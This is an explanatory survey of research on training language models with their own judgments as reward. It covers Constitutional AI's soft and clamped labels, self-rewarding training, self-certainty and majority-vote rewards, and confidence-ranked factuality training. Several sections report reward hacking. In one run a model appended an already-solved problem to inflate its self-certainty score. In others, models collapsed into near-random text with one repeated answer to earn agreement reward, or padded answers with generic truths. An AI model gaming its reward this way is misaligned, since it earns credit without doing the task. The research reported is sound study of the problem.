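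Consistency is a useful guide when a model's consistent answers are usually right, which becomes more true as models improve. But it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. The training labels do mark such errors. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" in all 30 samples, Anthropic's method gives a P(IK) target of 0, and training can lower the model's confidence on that question and perhaps on similar ones. Training apparently can't teach a general way of spotting these errors, though, because a firmly held false belief may look the same internally as a true one. Pretraining text contains many popular misconceptions, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say.

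Evidence from models' internal states supports the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated false answers produced by the same recall process as true facts from those with little connection to the question. Methods that use internal states to detect falsehoods did much worse on the first kind. For Llama, their AUROC on that kind was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

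Yax and colleagues tested small models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and compressed them to fit on a single graphics card. The models had to give their confidence without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a contradiction, for instance by recalling that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, and its answers may then stop being consistently wrong. The researchers didn't test how often that happens, or whether larger models can recognize more of their consistent errors.

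## Models that grade their own answers: Constitutional AI and self-rewarding training

Kadavath and colleagues found that a large pretrained model's probabilities over lettered options were well calibrated. Five months later, Anthropic was using such probabilities as training labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They also wanted to stop it from answering sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that", as their earlier assistant often did. Crowdworkers had rewarded those replies when comparing answers.

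### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI has two stages. The first starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with most harmful requests. For example, the researchers ask it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then ask it to identify what is harmful in that reply, and it writes a critique. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.

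The researchers ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of which a model had written. Each time, they drew one of 16 written principles, together called the "constitution", at random to guide the critique. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, so the gain seems to come mostly from the model's ability to rewrite on request, and less from accurately diagnosing its own faults. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on human judgments scored each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful.

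### From a choice to a soft label

The second stage is RLHF with a model's labels in place of the human labels for harmlessness. The fine-tuned assistant writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A *feedback model*, usually a pretrained model and not the assistant itself, is given the conversation, a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The researchers take its probabilities for the two letters and rescale them to sum to 1. This gives a *soft label*, which records how strongly the model favours one answer and not just which one it favours (a *hard label*).

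Suppose answer A explains why hacking the wifi is a bad idea and suggests asking the neighbour, while B only refuses. The feedback model gives 60% to "(A)", 20% to "(B)" and the rest to other tokens. Rescaled, the label for A is $t = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. If $d$ is the preference model's score for A minus its score for B, the usual pairwise loss extends to soft labels as

$$-t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

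The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = t$, which means $d = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. For $t = 0.75$, the best gap between the scores is about 1.1. With a hard label, $t = 1$, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart without limit.

The size of the gap $d$ matters because reinforcement learning acts on it. With the usual penalty $\beta$ for diverging from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a label of 0.75 multiplies those odds by 9, and a label of 0.98 multiplies them by about 2,400. If the feedback model is right only 75% of the time when it gives 98%, the assistant gets a far stronger push than the evidence justifies. Calibration therefore matters even when the feedback model picks the right answer. Bai and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated on a set of test comparisons.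 They also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but they give no figures.

They then had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, which made its choices more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the letter that followed got a probability near 0 or 1, which no longer reflected how unsure the model was. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each label would have restored some of that information but taken several times the computation. They instead *clamped* the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. In the example, 0.98 becomes 0.60, the ideal gap falls from 3.9 to 0.4, and the odds of A rise by a factor of 2.25. Without clamping, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses. A looser clamp, from 0.20 to 0.80, helped only slightly.

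Clamping preserves the direction of each preference and limits the damage from overconfident labels, but it doesn't make the labels calibrated. A judgment that should get 65% and one that should get 99% are both recorded as 60%, which understates the reliability of any judge that is right more than 60% of the time.

### What Constitutional AI improved

Bai and colleagues trained the preference model on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. To test the resulting assistants, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose the better answer at each step. Bai and colleagues converted about 18,400 such choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and report the scores only in charts.

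The 52-billion-parameter assistants trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Written reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. They were "virtually never evasive" and usually explained their objections.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method because the researchers told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The older assistant had learned from workers who had no such instruction, so the tests penalized it for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. A separate harmfulness score, which a model assigned to single conversations on a scale from 0 to 4, also fell during training with AI feedback. When trained for too long, some assistants became overly harsh or told users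 "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts.

The paper's main results don't cover whether the trained assistant is truthful. The researchers tested the judges on 438 comparisons that mixed honesty with helpfulness and harmlessness. They didn't report whether the assistant made fewer false statements or whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Calibrated labels about harm wouldn't guarantee either, because the principles concern harm and the labels measure which answer fits them better.

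### One model as writer and judge

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed while the assistant trains against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use the assistant itself as the judge, so training changes the judge too. If training improved the model's judgment along with its answers, each round would supply better labels for the next.

They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The judging examples had a human basis: a model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. This fine-tuned model is round 1. From then on, each round works as follows:

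1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the next version of the model on these pairs.

Round 2 used 3,964 pairs and round 3 used 6,942. Under the scoring instructions, an answer can earn up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none explicitly for being true.

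| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length, relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
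| ARC-Challenge, a test of school science | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

The answers clearly became more appealing. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, round 3 beat round 2 on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. The researchers' own blind judgments on 50 prompts showed the same trend. But answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The gains were smallest in maths and reasoning. While the win rate doubled, scores fell slightly on the two tests in the table with definite right answers, the closest the experiment came to measuring truthfulness. The researchers had expected scores on such tests to stay flat or fall, because the training prompts had little to do with them.

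The evidence that judging improved is weaker than the evidence about answers. Training on judging examples, which came from data that people had ranked, raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added three more points. The share of answers scored 5 by the model that were people's favourites rose in round 2 and fell slightly in round 3. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than self-training. With a different five-point scale, the model's agreement before training on judging was only 26.6%, compared with 65.1%.

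Later methods try to strengthen the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations and trains on the better ones. The worry is that if the judge stops improving, the model will start *reward hacking*, which means raising its reward without doing the task better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare individual steps of reasoning instead of whole answers.

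### When a judge favours its own text

The chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested preferred their own writing by about 16 percentage points of P(True). This preference might seem to make a model a very poor judge of its own writing.

How much this matters depends on how researchers use the score. In self-rewarding training, they pick the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers from the same model, so adding 16 points to each answer doesn't change which ones they pick. The bonus can change the result when a judge compares its own answer with another model's, or when a developer keeps every answer above a fixed threshold. For example, an answer that deserves a P(True) of 40% would get 56% and pass a filter set at 50%.

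A bias towards a particular *kind* of answer is worse, because it affects how a model ranks its own answers. If a judge likes long answers, the longest of the four will tend to win, and DPO will make the next model's answers longer. Answers did get longer across Yuan and colleagues' rounds, which fits this, although the longer answers may also have been more helpful. A bias towards confident answers would likewise make the next model's answers more confident, and Leng and colleagues found such a bias in a DPO-trained model used as a reward model.

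### Certainty as the whole reward

Some researchers have gone further and removed the written criteria and the human examples, leaving only the model's confidence. The best-known method of this kind is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Its reward is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

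$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution at token $i$, $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The formula does not use the correct answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0, one token at 70% and the others at 10% each would score 0.43, and one token at 97% and the others at 1% each would score 2.08.

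Apart from the reward, training is ordinary group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with seven solutions per problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 competition maths problems and compared it with versions trained on the correct answers or on the model's own most common answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | CRUXEval (predicting code output) | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) |
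|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

A model trained without access to the answers achieved most of the improvement in maths that a model trained with them did, and it did better on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the code result to longer and more explicit reasoning, which self-certainty can reward because the measure covers every token, not just the final answer.

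The timing suggests that training mostly brought out existing ability. After only ten updates, the model trained on self-certainty scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on correct answers was behind at that point but kept improving. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a more extreme case. It initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so a large part of its rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K came from learning to answer in the expected form. The 3B model's score on MMLU-Pro, the broadest test of knowledge, hardly changed.

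Self-certainty rose for both right and wrong answers. It separated them better after Intuitor training than after training on correct answers, so it was still a useful signal at the end of these runs. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure calibration error.

The method did fail when a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. At about update 100, the model in training learned to append a second problem that it had already solved. The easy extra text raised the average score, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training computed its own score, so the researchers concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents exploitation. Later runs contradict that as a general rule. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) trained three models with Intuitor, and all of them improved early and then got worse to varying degrees. On Qwen3-1.7B and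 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell to zero.

### Majority vote and collapse

Agreement among a model's samples can also serve as the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem, then gave a reward of 1 to each solution that reached the most common answer and 0 to the others.

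On two of their three sets of maths problems, this method worked as well as training on the correct answers, and at its peak the model was about twice as accurate as before on competition problems it hadn't trained on. The third set, DAPO, was the hardest and had about 17,000 problems. Accuracy there at first rose as fast as with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

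The model had found the best possible strategy for earning reward. If all 32 solutions end in the same answer, they all earn the full reward, whatever the problem was. The model can reach that agreement by solving the problem, but it is easier to ignore the problem and give the same answer every time.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate using correct answers for only 1% of the problems.
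- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. The researchers could select these without correct answers, by how often the model's samples agreed.
- They computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. Training was then much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

The last remedy freezes the majority answer to each problem, so it doesn't conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a frozen self-certainty scorer was the one that failed. A frozen scorer gives a score to any text, so a model can find text that the scorer overrates. A frozen majority answer may be wrong, but the model can't change it by giving every problem the same answer.

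### How confidence rises without accuracy

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how a majority-vote reward changes a model's answers to a single question. Ideal training under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and shrinks the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. Each step of real training moves the model only part of the way, but always in that direction.

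Suppose that when asked for Australia's capital, a model answers Sydney 40% of the time, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25%, and that each round of training doubles the odds of its most common answer.

| | Sydney (majority answer) | Canberra (correct) | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Round 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Round 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Round 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

If Canberra had started at 40%, it would have risen to 84% instead. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's own answers. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, that probability converges to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result.

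Training a model to give its most common answer every time explains both the early gains and the loss of calibration. If that answer is right on 60% of questions, but the model initially gives it only some of the time, training raises the accuracy of a single answer towards 60%. It also raises sample agreement towards 100% on every question, including the 40% that the model gets wrong. At the end, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. The AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence, so agreement no longer helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

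In a test on 25 maths problems, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small Qwen3 model on each problem, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more certain of whichever answer it had started with, right or wrong. The top answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

This account treats each question separately, but in real training, what a model learns from one problem affects its answers to others, so accuracy can rise further than the table allows. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in a typical batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch for their main model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

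The wrong votes did so little harm because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. A hundred unrelated pushes add up to only about ten times the size of one, while the shared part of the correct votes' pushes grows in proportion to their number. In a related test, Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, which left the direction of the update intact. The direction changed when they flipped the same share by a common rule, penalizing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. Rewards that favoured confident answers, or whatever a learned reward model preferred, also did worse than majority votes.

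So the damage from self-made labels depends less on how often they are wrong than on whether their errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, though their experiments were on maths. Even in maths, training on correct answers ended with better results than training on self-made labels. The same reasoning fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, because once a model gives one answer to everything, all its errors push training in the same direction.

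### When collapse happens

He et al. tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each. Performance rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance fell most slowly with self-certainty and majority vote. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

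Training on more problems unexpectedly made the model much less stable. Over 600 updates with majority voting, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one, after which the reward provides no further training signal and the model barely changes. With a steady supply of new problems, the model continues to be rewarded for agreement, and a general habit of giving the same answer earns reward on all of them. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model learned the wrong answers and still improved on other maths problems, much as Wilson and colleagues' analysis would predict.

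The starting model also affects how soon training collapses. With the same data and reward, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200, while a version of Qwen that had already trained on written reasoning stayed accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct answers. He et al. therefore suggest deliberately running a model to collapse, which takes little compute, to test whether it is worth training on correct answers.

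In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different experiments. Qwen models, which had extensive maths pretraining, could learn from self-made rewards on maths and science, but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama models failed in all three areas. A small Llama base model did learn from such rewards after the researchers gave it more maths pretraining and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Most of the successes above come from Qwen models and maths, so they may not carry over to other models and subjects.

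Recovering from a collapse seems to be harder than preventing one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions, with a bonus for varied answers. The model tended to collapse into giving the same letter for most of the questions. In one set-up, a model that had already collapsed needed a larger bonus to recover than a fresh model needed to avoid collapsing. A developer who notices the problem late may have to return to an earlier copy of the model.

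### Checking can be easier than answering

A model can recognize a right answer without being able to produce it reliably, which is a good reply to the argument that a closed loop adds no information. For example, finding two factors of a large number is hard, but checking them only requires multiplication. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. Where this gap exists, a model's verdict on its own answer contains information that the answer alone does not, because the model has done a further, easier computation. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models improved faster at checking than at answering also suggests such a gap.

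He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict set the reward. Both Qwen3 models they trained became more accurate with this reward than with one for confidence. The verdicts became less reliable at around update 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried, so the result depends on whether the model can follow the instruction to check.

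Countdown is close to ideal for self-grading because checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic. An assistant's factual claims are often very hard for it to check. To check whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model without a search tool has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer, and if that memory is consistently wrong, the check will be wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's judgment of its own performance with a measured result, but that result depends on how far the model's own samples agree, and the samples can all repeat the same error. The outside information in this training comes from a separate reward for correct answers. For unlabelled factual claims, the most a model can use from its own memory is the difference between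 what it recalls firmly and what it recalls weakly.

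## Ranking factual claims by the model's own confidence

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, and a model is more confident in some than in others. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt and ranked them by the model's confidence in their claims. They used the resulting preference pairs in direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the higher-ranked answers more probable. They also built a version that checks the claims against Wikipedia, so their experiment shows how much worse the results are when the ranking relies on the model's memory alone.

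### From claims to a preference pair

The version without reference text works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact.
3. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a specific question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". The vaguer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" also allows "basketball", so a model that knows the instrument could look unsure.
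4. Llama 1 7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".
5. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the average over all its claims is the answer's score.
6. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair.

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of the eighteenth-century writer Mary Wollstonecraft, and one answer makes four claims. The sample counts in this example are invented.

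| Claim | Question | Most common answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1759 | In what year was Mary Wollstonecraft born? | 1759 (18 of 20) | 0.90 |
| She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | Which book on women's rights did she publish in 1792? | *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (20 of 20) | 1.00 |
| She ran a school in Newington Green | Where did she run a school? | Newington Green (8 of 20) | 0.40 |
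| She died in Paris | In which city did she die? | London (14 of 20) | 0.70 |

The confidence scores in the table average 0.75. Another biography makes the same first two claims, but adds that she died in London (0.70) and that the novelist Mary Shelley was her daughter (1.00). Its average is 0.90, so DPO trains the model towards it and away from the one in the table.

That is the right choice, since Wollstonecraft did die in London, but the false claim about Paris did not cause it. A claim's score is the size of the largest group of answers, *whether or not the claim belongs to that group*, so "Paris" and "London" both get 0.70. The biography in the table lost because it mentioned the school, a true detail on which the model's answers vary more. The score is therefore closer to P(IK), confidence that the model can answer a question, than to P(True), confidence in a particular answer. Training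 on this score can still reduce errors, because a model is more often wrong where its answers vary, and the training moves it towards subjects on which it is more reliable.

Averaging also rewards leaving things out. If the biography in the table left out the school, it would score 0.87 instead of 0.75, even though it would contain one fewer true fact.

### Counting correct and incorrect claims

Tian and colleagues trained on ten biographies of each of 296 people and tested on 59 other people. For the medical task, they trained on 150 conditions and tested on 50, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question. Each task produced up to about 13,000 preference pairs.

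The Wikipedia version differs only in how it scores claims. It uses FActScore, an automatic fact-checker that splits a text into claims and checks each against the relevant Wikipedia article. The tests also used FActScore to count claims. The table gives the average number of claims per answer, and the "before" rows show models that had received only supervised fine-tuning on the task.

| Model and scoring | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect | Medical: share correct |
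|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% | 10.8 | 6.3 | 63% |
| Llama 1, confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 64% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 71% |
| Llama 2, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 64% |
| Llama 2, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78% |

On Llama 1's biographies, confidence scoring removed 76% of the incorrect claims, but also 23% of the correct ones. Wikipedia scoring removed nearly as many errors and added a correct claim. Llama 2's biographies ended with almost the same number of errors under both methods, but with nearly six more correct claims under Wikipedia scoring. So for biographies, the main drawback of scoring without a reference was lost detail.

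Confidence scoring made Llama 1's medical answers longer, however, adding an average of 1.6 correct claims and 0.6 incorrect ones, so the share of correct claims hardly changed. Only Wikipedia scoring increased correct claims and reduced incorrect ones on both tasks.

Every experiment measured confidence using samples from Llama 1, so the Llama 2 results show that one model's confidence can help train a related model, which isn't quite self-evaluation. The method also helped Llama 2 Chat, an assistant already trained with RLHF. Correct claims in its biographies rose from 19.0 to 20.9 and incorrect ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8, though its medical answers barely improved.

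In a test with 12 samples per question, training produced biographies that were 84% correct when a crude word-matching program decided which answers meant the same thing, and 79% correct when GPT-3.5 decided. Both training methods made the writing plainer, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

Human raters confirmed the improvement for Llama 1 with Wikipedia scoring, where the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. They didn't rate the version scored by the model's own confidence. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained models were better calibrated, so the evidence is only about truthfulness.

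### Judging the claim itself

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept most of this procedure in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* but scored each claim by P(True), the probability the model assigns to the claim itself being true. "She died in Paris" and "She died in London" therefore get separate scores.

P(True) was clearly overconfident without further training, so the researchers first sampled the model's answers to about 50,000 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 multiple-choice questions, and compared them with known correct answers. They then trained the model to prefer "true" for its right answers and "false" for its wrong ones. The method needs no labels for the biographies, but it does rely on this large set of other questions with known answers.

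This extra training made Llama 2 7B better at judging answers on all five multiple-choice tests. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on MMLU and from 0.80 to 0.85 on a commonsense test. On TruthfulQA it reached only 0.59, up from 0.51, so the model still had trouble recognising popular falsehoods. Before the training, choosing the MMLU option with the highest P(True) gave 43.3% accuracy, slightly below the 44.8% the model got by answering directly. After the training, this method gave 49.9%.

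The next table shows what happened to Llama 2's biographies when the researchers used each signal to build DPO pairs.

| Signal used for ranking | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Sample agreement, as in Tian and colleagues | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| P(True), without extra training | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| P(True), with extra training | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

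The extra training accounts for most of the gain over the original model. It also made the biographies longer, with 3.3 more correct claims and 1.8 more incorrect ones. Results were better on Llama 1, where correct claims rose from 7.7 to 8.5 and incorrect ones fell from 16.9 to 13.5. Sample agreement did much worse here than in the original experiments, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they used far fewer training prompts.

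### Errors that the model repeats every time

The main objection to ranking claims by the model's confidence is that a model can be as confident in an error as in a fact. If all 20 samples repeat the error, the claim scores 1.00, higher than many true claims, and training favours answers that include it. P(True) also relies on what the model has learned, so it has a similar weakness.

Comparing confidence scoring with the Wikipedia version gives a rough measure of how well confidence can replace a reference. On biographies of well-known people, confidence scoring achieved 88% of the Wikipedia version's gain in the share of correct claims for Llama 1, 75% for Llama 2 and 77% for Llama 2 Chat. On medical questions, the figures were 16%, 47% and 20%.

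Confident errors may not explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from the scoring rule that doesn't account for a claim's content, and part from using FActScore both to train the Wikipedia version and to test it. The comparison can also understate the problem of confident errors. If every sampled answer contains the same false claim, both answers in every pair contain it, and even a perfect fact-checker can't produce a pair that trains the model to drop it.

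Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

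They then tested how well several signals separate right answers from wrong ones in four models. A measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples. Its AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. P(True) scored lower on the varying errors, at 0.67 to 0.85, but still reached 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent ones. This supports the choice of P(True) to rank claims, although P(True) misses many self-consistent errors. The result also fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence tends to follow consistency on unfamiliar subjects.

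A second model can often help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier that uses a second model's internal activations improved detection for all four models. A developer could use a second model to score claims, but the method would then no longer rely on self-evaluation alone.

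### What factual pairs cost in helpfulness

Counting correct claims doesn't measure whether people would want the answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama 2 70B on a mix of two kinds of preference pair. For one kind, the model itself judged how well answers followed instructions. For the other, answers to factual prompts were ranked by their share of correct claims, which a separate system checked against retrieved text. The experiment therefore measures how much training for factuality makes answers less useful to people, regardless of which signal identifies the correct claims.

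An earlier test on a 7-billion-parameter model shows why the ranked answers should come from the model being trained. After DPO, 41.6% of the model's biographical claims were correct when both answers in each pair were its own, but only 23.5% were correct when the preferred answer was written with access to retrieved documents and the rejected one was the model's own. The answers written with documents were more accurate than the model's own, but the model probably learned from them to write as if it had the documents, and made up the details.

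In the main experiment, GPT-4 compared each model's replies to 805 general instructions with those of the model trained only on instruction-following pairs.

| Training | Win rate | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
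| Both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Both, after fine-tuning on the model's own factual answers | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training only on instruction-following pairs added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones per biography. Training only on factuality pairs reduced errors, but compared with instruction-following pairs alone, it raised the win rate much less and produced biographies that were 22% shorter. Training on both kinds of pairs seemed to remove the shortfall in helpfulness.

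A later replication greatly weakens the evidence that factuality training doesn't reduce helpfulness. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the 70B models and again found that the full method made biographies more accurate, but its win rate was 37.7%, down from 51.2% in the original study. The reason for the difference is unclear, because they had to replace the unreleased reward models, used a newer version of the GPT-4 judge, and trained each model only once.

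### Rewarding detail and relevance

A model can also become less helpful while making more true claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this from early experiments with reinforcement learning. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said it had few details about his work, and filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

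Their reward for a correctly formatted answer combines three terms:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that web searches support. The first term is close to *precision*, the share of claims that are correct. The second term rewards detail. The variable $W$ measures relevance, and is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The first term also slightly favours longer answers, because 3 correct claims out of 4 score 0.60 and 30 out of 40 score 0.73.

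The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six tests. Win rates are against the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
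| All three, with ten times that weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with general truths. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance term lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model, so its reward has no separate term for detail. DPO with pairs of similar length reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

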